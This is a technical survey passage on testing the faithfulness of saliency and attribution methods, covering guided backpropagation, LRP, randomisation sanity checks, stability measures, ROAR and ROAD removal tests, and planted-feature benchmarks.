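Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain the failure in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* by analysing how guided backpropagation treats each small patch of an image in a network with one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a layer of random output weights.

1. The signal that reaches each filter from the chosen class is an output weight. The method sets negative signals to zero, so only filters with positive weights remain.
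2. The ReLU blocks every filter that did not respond to the patch in the forward pass. The filters that remain all resemble the patch at least a little.
3. The method adds these filters together. Their random differences cancel, and the part they share, which looks like the patch, remains.

Over the whole image, this approximately redraws the photograph, whichever class the user chose. The plain gradient keeps the negative signals in step 1. About half of the filters then enter the sum with a minus sign, so the shared part cancels too and the map is noise, which is the appropriate result for a random network.

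Deconvolution omits step 2, so it also produces noise here. But if the network has max pooling, the backward signal goes mostly to places where a filter responded, and the picture reappears.

The redrawing depends on small filters, because reproducing a small patch takes far fewer random filters than reproducing a whole image. Nie and colleagues found that a random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a random network with 70,000 hidden units and no local filters, even though they had shrunk the image for the second network.

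In a trained network, the first layer's filters mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the guided backpropagation map. Later convolutional layers remove more of the background. This explains why the maps look so clean. Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomised the layers above them, which turn the detected patterns into a choice of class, and the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

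They confirmed this by computing maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images. The two maps differed much more with the plain gradient than with guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda until VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps barely changed.

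### Rules that pass on only positive shares

Sixt and colleagues found a related failure in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with rules such as ZPlus, which give relevance only to positive contributions. Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30 per cent to the second. The second unit passes 40 per cent to the first unit below and 60 per cent to the second. The table shows how a relevance of 1 is divided at each layer on the way down from each of two starting points, which stand for two classes.

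| Layers passed | Start at the first unit | Start at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers the two classes have almost the same map. Each layer mixes the shares, and without negative shares later layers cannot separate them again. Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens for nearly any long sequence of such layers. The choice of class then affects only the total relevance, and scaling each heatmap to a fixed colour range removes that difference.

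Negative shares prevent the mixing. If each unit passes 1.5 to the unit directly below it and −0.5 to the other, the two starting points give (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5) after two layers. These results stay distinct, but the scores grow large and nearly cancel, which may be why rules with large negative shares gave noisy maps in the experiments.

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs, comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the rules with this problem and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. With ZPlus, a picture of a cat and a dog gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

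LRP with the basic rule (the epsilon rule with a negligible ε) did not have the problem. Neither did DeepLIFT, in which positive and negative contributions influence each other as they pass back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues changed DeepLIFT to keep these contributions separate, it failed, as their theory predicted.

Many LRP users combine rules, with the basic or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the maps from such a combination changed when the weights were randomised. But the upper layers could only brighten or darken whole areas, and the fine detail, which came from the lower layers, stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination didn't solve the problem. One of Zennit's ready-made composites uses this combination, so its users should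 compare the maps for two classes before interpreting the fine detail.

A map that does not depend on the class may still be adequate for some tasks. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local patterns are predictive and the images contain little conflicting evidence.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Two of the critics' objections concern the setup of the test, and a third concerns what it rewards.

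In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, who also develop Captum, tested Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by x − x′, the difference between input and baseline. Without this factor, the maps for an Inception network looked random from the third step of randomisation onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high as with it.

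The result was different for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained the language model BERT to classify sentences from film reviews. Its attribution scores changed as soon as the first layer was randomised, whether or not the scores were multiplied by the input. Embeddings have no visible outlines that this multiplication could copy into the scores. The researchers also summed the scores within each word's embedding, so positive and negative values could cancel.

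They recommend comparing the scores with and without the factor, which Captum's `multiply_by_inputs` setting makes easy. Including the factor is not an error, because a pixel equal to its baseline value contributes nothing to the change in output, whatever the network's weights. Complete scores for two different networks must therefore both be zero at those pixels. The test does show the risk that a viewer will mistake the photograph's outline for something the network learned.

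Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, but a map for a random network that responds to bright strokes may highlight it too. Similarity between the two maps is then weak evidence about the method. ImageNet photographs mostly show one centred object, so they could cause the same problem.

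They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ.

- They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged pictures. The guided backpropagation maps for intact digits now clearly differed between this network and a random one.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name.
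- They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one from a fixed list of five classes. Its accuracy was about 77 per cent. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both pictures.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed all three tests. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

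That conclusion goes too far, and it rests on example pictures without similarity scores. Their tests compare different networks, and training can make the convolutional layers filter out an irrelevant object. Guided backpropagation would show such a change because it depends on those layers. Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues compared different classes within one network, where guided backpropagation still fails. The findings are compatible because the method can show which parts of an image get through the convolutional layers but reveals little about why the network predicted one class over another.

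Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, observe that uninformative maps easily score well on the weight-randomisation test. A program that ignores the network and returns new random scores each time would get a perfect result, because no two of its maps would be alike.

They also show that randomising weights from the top layer down preserves much of the network's behaviour. Suppose two hidden units have activations of 10 and 0.1, and their output weights are redrawn at random from the same normal distribution. The first unit still contributes more to the output than the second in 99.4 per cent of cases. A faithful method should therefore keep crediting whatever activates the first unit, which would lower its score on the test.

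In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two revised tests and report that both give more reliable results. One averages the maps over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that noise in the maps isn't mistaken for a change. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, which avoids comparing pairs of maps.

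Given these objections, failing a weight-randomisation test is informative mainly when the failure can be explained, as it can for guided backpropagation and ZPlus. These methods ignore some layers, so they can't help someone debug those layers. Without such an explanation, a high similarity between the scores before and after randomisation may come from the input factor, the task or the activations that survived randomisation. Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights, as many useless scores also do.

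*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with built-in saliency maps and checks them with the layer-by-layer weight randomisation test. The maps changed a lot when the weights were randomised, and the paper takes this as a sign that they highlight the regions the model uses. The test cannot support that conclusion, because maps that highlight the wrong regions could change just as much.

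### Small changes to the input

A common measure for the second expectation is *maximum sensitivity*. It searches the neighbourhood of an input x for the point y whose scores differ most from those at x:

SENS = max ‖A(y) − A(x)‖ / ‖A(x)‖, over all y within a distance r of x,

where A(x) is the list of scores and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list, treated as a vector. A value of 0.1 means that the scores changed by at most 10 per cent of their overall size. By default, Captum lets each input value move by up to r and tries random points in that range. For six short film reviews with r = 0.03, Kokhlikyan and colleagues got values between 0.02 and 0.05 with Integrated Gradients.

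Maximum sensitivity is far higher where Integrated Gradients scores jump, as they can on the "maximum" network. With r = 0.02, the input (1.01, 1) can be changed to (0.99, 1.02). The scores then change from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.02), although the output rises only from 1.01 to 1.02. The maximum sensitivity is 1.42 for Integrated Gradients and 0.04 for the Shapley value.

Random sampling can miss such a jump. In this example, x₂ is the larger input at about 28 per cent of the points in range. A sample of five random points would include none of them 19 per cent of the time, and the program would then report at most 0.02 instead of 1.42. The reported number is therefore a lower limit on the true value.

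Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* that an attacker can greatly alter an image's attribution map through barely visible changes to the image, while the predicted class stays the same. Researchers often measure the effect by the share of the highest-scoring pixels that the original and altered maps have in common.

*Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the curvature of the surfaces on which the output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to these surfaces, so where one bends sharply, a short move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output.

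For the "maximum" network, the points with an output of 1 form a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The gradient is (1, 0) on the side where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is smaller, and (0, 1) on the side where x₂ is 1 and x₁ is smaller. A network with many ReLUs has many corners, though most are less sharp.

They round the corners by replacing each ReLU with the smooth function softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, where a smaller β gives a rounder bend. With β = 10, the gradient of the "maximum" network is (0.52, 0.48) at (1.01, 1) and (0.43, 0.57) at (0.99, 1.02), so it no longer jumps. But the smoothed network outputs 1.07 at the first point instead of 1.01. The steadier scores are therefore for a slightly different function, which matters to a user who wants to explain the original one.

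People can also build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on. If a model's developer has a reason to mislead, a stable and plausible attribution map is therefore only weak evidence of what the model relies on.

Attribution scores can be stable without reflecting what a network has learned. In their 2021 randomisation experiments, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the maximum sensitivity of Integrated Gradients with r = 0.02, averaged over ten inputs.

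| Network | Scores | Trained | All or nearly all layers randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (images) | with the factor x − x′ | 0.289 | 0.318 |
| Inception (images) | without it | 0.262 | 0.295 |
| BERT (text) | with the factor x − x′ | 0.330 | 0.281 |
| BERT (text) | without it | 0.035 | 0.033 |

Randomising the weights made little difference, and for BERT the scores became slightly more stable. A method that returned the same map for every input would score 0, the best possible result.

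### Is the method unstable, or the network?

In the "maximum" example, the jump in Integrated Gradients' attributions is arguably correct, because a different input now determines the output. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Rethinking Robustness* that stability tests treat two inputs as similar because they look alike or have similar numbers, but the network may treat them very differently. A weakness of the network is then mistaken for a weakness of the attribution method.

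In one example, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value made a classifier mislabel about half of the noisy copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 made it mislabel 85 per cent. Tests usually discard mislabelled copies, but the logit can change a great deal before the label does.

Kiourti and colleagues therefore call two inputs similar only if they are close and the logit of the predicted class differs by at most a chosen amount δ. For each input, they train a small image generator to produce such neighbours, which takes between 46 seconds and about 3 minutes. They then measure the average distance between the input's attribution scores and those of its neighbours.

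The comparison of the measures used a good and a poor classifier for each of three image collections. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, their accuracies were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 classifier but fourth for the poor one. On chest X-rays, it ranked guided backpropagation third for the good classifier and last for the poor one. On each collection, the new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both classifiers.

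A constant order is only limited support, because a method may really be steadier on one network than on another if the two compute different functions, and a good measure should then show the difference. The experiments also used a large δ of 5. If the other logits stay fixed, a change of 5 in the predicted class's logit multiplies or divides the odds of that class by about 148. The measure doesn't divide by the size of the scores, so halving every score would halve a method's result.

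The new definition doesn't resolve the problem in the "maximum" example either. The two points are close together and their outputs differ by only 0.01, so the measure would still penalise Integrated Gradients for the jump. But the network has switched from one input to the other, so it reached those similar outputs in different ways.

Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful. They measured faithfulness by removing pixels and comparing the change in output with the pixels' attribution scores. They ask whether there is a trade-off between stability and faithfulness, which is plausible for SmoothGrad because it gets steadier scores by averaging in the network's behaviour at other inputs.

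## Tests that remove the features ranked as important

If attribution scores are faithful, removing the features with the highest scores should change the model's output more than removing other features. Most comparisons of attribution methods on images rely on some version of this test. The results depend heavily on how the tester removes features and whether the tester uses the original model or a copy retrained on the altered inputs.

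### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

A *deletion curve* shows the model's output as a program removes features one at a time, starting with the highest score. A good ranking makes the curve fall quickly. An *insertion curve* shows the output as the program adds features to the baseline in the same order, so a good ranking makes the curve rise quickly. Some researchers also remove features starting with the lowest score, in which case a good ranking makes the output fall slowly.

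Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give a common summary of a deletion curve, the "area over the perturbation curve":

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [F(x) − F(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 1, …, L,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals and L is the number of removals.

*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, which are common in work on text, look at a single cut. If T is the group of features with the highest scores, then

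comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without T), and
sufficiency = F(x) − F(x with only T).

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, which means the model needed T, and low sufficiency, which means T alone nearly reproduces the output.

These measures use only the order of the scores. *Sensitivity-n*, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, also uses their sizes. It compares the sum of the scores of n features with the fall in output when those features are removed. The scores satisfy sensitivity-n if the two are equal for every group of n features, but in practice researchers report the correlation between them. When n is the total number of features, sensitivity-n is the same as completeness.

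*Infidelity* averages the squared gap over random changes I to the input:

INFD = average of [Σᵢ Iᵢaᵢ − (F(x) − F(x − I))]².

For the gradient, Iᵢ is the amount by which feature i changes. Scores such as Integrated Gradients already include the factor x − x′, so for them the Iᵢ in the sum is 1 if feature i is removed and 0 otherwise, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain.

The table shows the measures for the "maximum" network at (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). T is the single top feature, and infidelity gives equal weight to removing x₁, removing x₂ and removing both.

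| Scores | Deletion curve | AOPC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (2, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value (1.5, 0.5) | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Ablation (1, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| LIME (1.33, 0.33) | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Wrong order (0, 2) | 2, 2, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 1.67 |

The first four methods rank x₁ above x₂, so only infidelity separates them. The LIME scores have the lowest possible infidelity, even though they add up to 1.67 instead of 2. This result depends on which groups of features the tester removes. Ablation gets an infidelity of 0 if the tester removes only one feature at a time, as do Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value if the tester always removes both. No scores can satisfy both sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2 here, because the first requires (1, 0) and the second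 requires a sum of 2.

### Six scores of 0.00

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also used Captum to compute the infidelity of Integrated Gradients on the six film reviews from their maximum-sensitivity test, with noise drawn from N(0, 0.03). The classifier's probabilities were 1 for the three positive reviews and between 0.60 and 0.78 for the three negative ones. The infidelity was 0.00 for all six reviews.

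An infidelity below 0.005 rounds to 0.00, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 0.07 in the predicted probability. A method that gives every word a score of zero has an infidelity equal to the mean squared change in the output, so it would also have received 0.00 if the noise usually changed the probability by less than 0.07.

For the "maximum" network, with noise of standard deviation 0.03 on each input, infidelity is 0 for the gradient (1, 0), 0.0009 for the useless scores (0, 0) and 0.0018 for the wrong scores (0, 1). All three round to 0.00 at two decimal places. The six values in the sentiment table are consistent with good attributions, but also with scores of zero for every input.

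Infidelity would be easier to interpret if it were divided by the mean squared change in the output, because all-zero scores would then always get 1. For the earlier table, this gives 0.2 for Integrated Gradients, 0.1 for the Shapley value and 1 for the wrong order.

### When the input itself is strange

Removing features usually creates inputs unlike the training data. If the removed pixels in a photograph become grey dots, the model's output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

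Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network couldn't use it.

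A steep deletion curve is therefore ambiguous. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review, found that removing the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but the curve then levelled off. The review connects this to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network, and notes that occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation were not affected. Integrated Gradients may have found the pixels that most easily confuse the network, which are not necessarily the ones it normally relies on.

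A more natural replacement doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may leave in place the information that the test is meant to remove. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared colours for covering segments of a photograph. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than using one colour for all segments, and the difference grew as the segments became smaller. With many small segments, the result is a coarse version of the original picture.

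### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to retrain the network after every removal, a test they call ROAR (remove and retrain). The procedure is as follows.

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the highest scores by the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

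Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. The experiments used ResNet-50 on three collections: ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They tested 18 sets of scores, with five networks trained for each setting. The controls were a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after removing 90 per cent of the pixels.

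| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Squared SmoothGrad of the gradient | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

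The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation generally did worse than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. When it was applied to the gradient on Birdsnap, accuracy stayed at 65.02 per cent, almost as high as with the intact photographs. Only VarGrad and the version of SmoothGrad that averages squared scores did much better than random. Hooker and colleagues state that the three basic methods did worse than random at every fraction of pixels removed, but their full results contain exceptions. With 10 per cent of the pixels removed, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three collections.

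The signs of the scores partly explain the poor result. A pixel with a large negative score goes to the bottom of the ranking, although the network uses it. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic scores before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random.

Retraining also means that ROAR measures whether the removed pixels carried information that a new network can't find elsewhere in the image, while an attribution is supposed to describe the original network. If two features are redundant, as in the "either" network, the new network can use whichever one is left.

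To support ROAR, Hooker and colleagues compared models with and without retraining on artificial data. They generated 16 features that all contained a shared disturbance, four of which also contained the signal for the label. They removed the 12 features without signal first, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. A linear model without retraining lost accuracy quickly, whereas retrained models lost none until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking.

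However, the best linear model for such data generally gives weight to the 12 features, because they help it subtract the shared disturbance. They are suppressor variables, like the drift in the instrument example. The original model did depend on them, so its fall in accuracy was at least partly a correct result. ROAR's result was correct about where the signal is but wrong about which features the original model used.

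### The shape of the removed region

ROAR fills every removed pixel with the same colour, so a new network can detect where the pixels are missing. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned that these positions give the network extra cues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give an example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, where the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on that side. The new network can use the hole's position to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the good method scores poorly.

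Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a ResNet-18 only on masks, which showed the pixels a method had marked but not their values. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy was almost 80 per cent with the masks, compared with 85 per cent with the full photographs.

The leak may also explain an odd result from Hooker and colleagues, who also ran ROAR in reverse, keeping the pixels with the highest scores. On Birdsnap, keeping only the top tenth of pixels by Integrated Gradients gave an accuracy of 62.64 per cent, keeping only the bottom tenth gave 60.30 per cent, and keeping a random tenth gave about 38 per cent. The positions of the pixels probably helped at both ends of the ranking, although the bottom tenth also includes the pixels with the most negative scores, which may be informative themselves.

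Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels harder to recognise. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel becomes 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to detect exact averages.

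They tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight sets of scores, based on Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. The table gives the rank correlation between two tests' rankings of the eight sets.

| Tests compared | One fixed colour | Averages of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first and lowest scores first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same two orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
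| With and without retraining, highest scores first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest scores first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, how well a method did in one test barely predicted how well it did in another. Retraining the model made little difference if the pixels were filled with averages of their neighbours instead, so ROAD skips it. Evaluating one method then took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

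Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they measure faithfulness, because they may share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found one that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred attribution maps before the test, either with a Gaussian filter or by replacing each score with the largest one nearby. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add any information about the network. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons with the Gaussian filter and in 74 with the nearby maximum. The figures for ROAD were 78 and 76.

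The reason seems to be that blurred maps remove pixels in blocks. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 70.99 per cent, compared with 28.15 per cent when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area. Scattered pixels are easier to estimate from their neighbours than the contents of a large hole. The averaging in ROAD also estimates removed pixels from their neighbours, which would explain why it has the same bias.

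Before any blurring, a measure of mask smoothness accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. This casts doubt on the large advantage of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad in the original experiment, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects. It also affects Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse by design. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) suggests that smoothness may have helped Grad-CAM in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, and reports that smoothing its own method's maps removed the difference between the two.

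Song and colleagues suggest reporting the smoothness of the masks with ROAR results, but they don't advise against using ROAR. A random block is also a useful control, because if a method scores no better than the block, its score may come from the shape of its masks.

### Whether the measures agree

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their checks from psychology, where researchers ask whether different raters and different tests give consistent results. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared the gradient, input × gradient, a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT, and deep Taylor decomposition, a backward-pass method that gives only positive scores. They used an edge detector as a control.

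The ranking of the methods depended on the colour that replaced the deleted features. When the program deleted the highest-scoring features first, input × gradient ranked best with the average colour, and SHAP ranked best with random colours. Deleting the lowest-scoring features first reversed the order. Input × gradient then ranked last, and the edge detector, which ignores the network, was among the best.

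Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal. First, an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of one colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Second, input × gradient and SHAP give some pixels negative scores, so deleting pixels from the lowest score up starts with the most negative ones. On the 1,600 images where the network was less confident, both methods did better than random when pixels were deleted in this order.

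They also tested whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Their statistic, Krippendorff's α, is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if it varies as much as expected by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they excluded the edge detector, whose rank was very consistent. The method with the best average may therefore not be the best for the image a user wants to explain.

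Different measures also agreed poorly with one another. One measure correlates each pixel's score with the effect of replacing that pixel alone, which is the practical version of sensitivity-1. Across the images, the correlation between this measure and AOPC ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. Tomsett and colleagues stress that testing a single network can show only that such measures may be unreliable, not that they always are.

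Later work tries to reduce the dependence on any single choice. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) aim for consistent benchmarks by separating the deletion test from the way it fills in missing pixels. The LATEC benchmark, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), ranks methods for images, 3D volumes and point clouds using several measures for each criterion, and reports how much those measures agree. Its five best methods still performed well when tested under other reasonable settings. This is evidence of stability within one benchmark, which is easier to achieve than agreement between benchmarks.

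### Whether any ranking has held

Hooker et al. and Rong et al. both tested Integrated Gradients alone and with SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, so their results can be compared. All the tests in the table include retraining.

| Test | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Birdsnap, top 90 per cent removed, fixed colour | squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad, no averaging, SmoothGrad |
| Birdsnap, bottom 90 per cent removed, fixed colour | SmoothGrad, no averaging, squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad |
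| CIFAR-10, highest scores first, fixed colour | no averaging, VarGrad, squared SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad |
| CIFAR-10, lowest scores first, fixed colour | SmoothGrad, no averaging, squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad |
| CIFAR-10, either order, averages of neighbours | SmoothGrad, no averaging, squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad |

SmoothGrad ranks either first or last in every row. The order in the last row appears most often, and it is nearly the reverse of the order that made ROAR's results well known. It isn't conclusive either, because SmoothGrad was the least faithful method in the 2025 experiments by Kiourti and colleagues, which also removed pixels.

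More recent publications have not produced a ranking of methods that others confirm. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) found their new method about as faithful as established ones, but add that no single measure is neutral between families of methods. To test Grad-CAM and similar methods, they delete whole regions, because deleting single pixels doesn't suit such coarse maps.

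A published ranking is thus a weak guide to choosing a method unless the model, the data and the way of removing features are close to the user's own. Running the test on their own model is more informative, provided that they use at least two replacement values and both orders of removal, with a random block and an edge detector as controls. If the ranking of the methods changes with the replacement value, the test has not shown which method is more faithful.

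## Tests with known correct answers

Nobody knows which features a network trained on ordinary data uses, so a removal test has no correct answer to compare with. To create cases with a known answer, some researchers add a feature to the training data that reveals the label, such as a watermark on every picture of one class, and train a network on that data. They check that the network relies on the planted feature, for example by adding it to new inputs and seeing whether the prediction changes. Then they compute attributions and see whether the planted feature gets the high scores.

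A planted feature imitates a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Engineers often use attribution to look for such patterns. Their success seems to depend a lot on whether they already suspect the pattern.

### Backgrounds, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty skies and bamboo forests with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned to use the background.

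One study used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the maps of 15 attribution methods with two ideal maps. The plain ideal map gives all the credit to the background and none to the animal. The weighted ideal map multiplies the plain map by the scores that the same method gives to the background without an animal. Most methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70 with the plain map, but squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad were below 0.08, probably because they concentrate their scores on a few pixels instead of filling the background evenly. With the weighted map, every method was between 0.78 and 0.98, and those two scored highest.

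Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify the planted background. However, the weighted map is a lenient standard because it comes partly from the method being tested. A method that scored every background wrongly, making the same mistakes with and without the animal, would still match the map.

The methods did worse with two other faults. In one experiment, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the training labels. They compared maps of the same image from two networks, one of which had been trained on that image with the wrong label. The SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 or more for every method, so a viewer would struggle to spot the wrong label. The network trained on the flipped labels reached 93.2 per cent accuracy on its training data. If that accuracy was measured against the flipped labels, the network failed to learn up to two-thirds of them, and similar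 maps are the right result for those images.

The other experiment compared attribution maps for pictures of clothes from a network trained on clothes with maps from networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. For Integrated Gradients, the maps from the right and wrong networks had a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.7, but the rank correlation of their pixels was about zero. A viewer could see the same shirt in both maps and not realise that one network had never been trained on clothes.

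They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
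| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants who saw Integrated Gradients explanations gave the same median rating to the classifier without defects and the one that relied on backgrounds. They firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions when they know less about the task than they do about dog breeds.

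*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reused this design to check new faithfulness tests. Squared SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients did better on those tests than plain Integrated Gradients, and its maps were more similar to the expected map.

### Making the network depend on the planted feature

The birds-and-dogs experiment shows that the background was enough for the network, but not that the network ignored the animals. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on backgrounds alone, animals alone and both together. A map that gives some credit to the animal may therefore be correct. Even a background with the animal cut out can reveal the animal, because the hole has the animal's shape.

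*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced BAM, a benchmark that compares attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. It requires only that a feature matter more in one member of the pair than in the other. Yang and Kim found that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues argue that BAM requires a high score for an object that predicts the label in a scene classifier, even though the network could get every answer right from the scene alone.

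Their solution was to make the original features useless by assigning labels at random to photographs of two similar bird species. They then altered every picture with a positive label in one of five ways: adding a watermark, blurring the edges, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe or adding noise to a stripe. A network could then do better than guessing only by using the alteration. With 200 test images, the probability of reaching 95 per cent accuracy by luck is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

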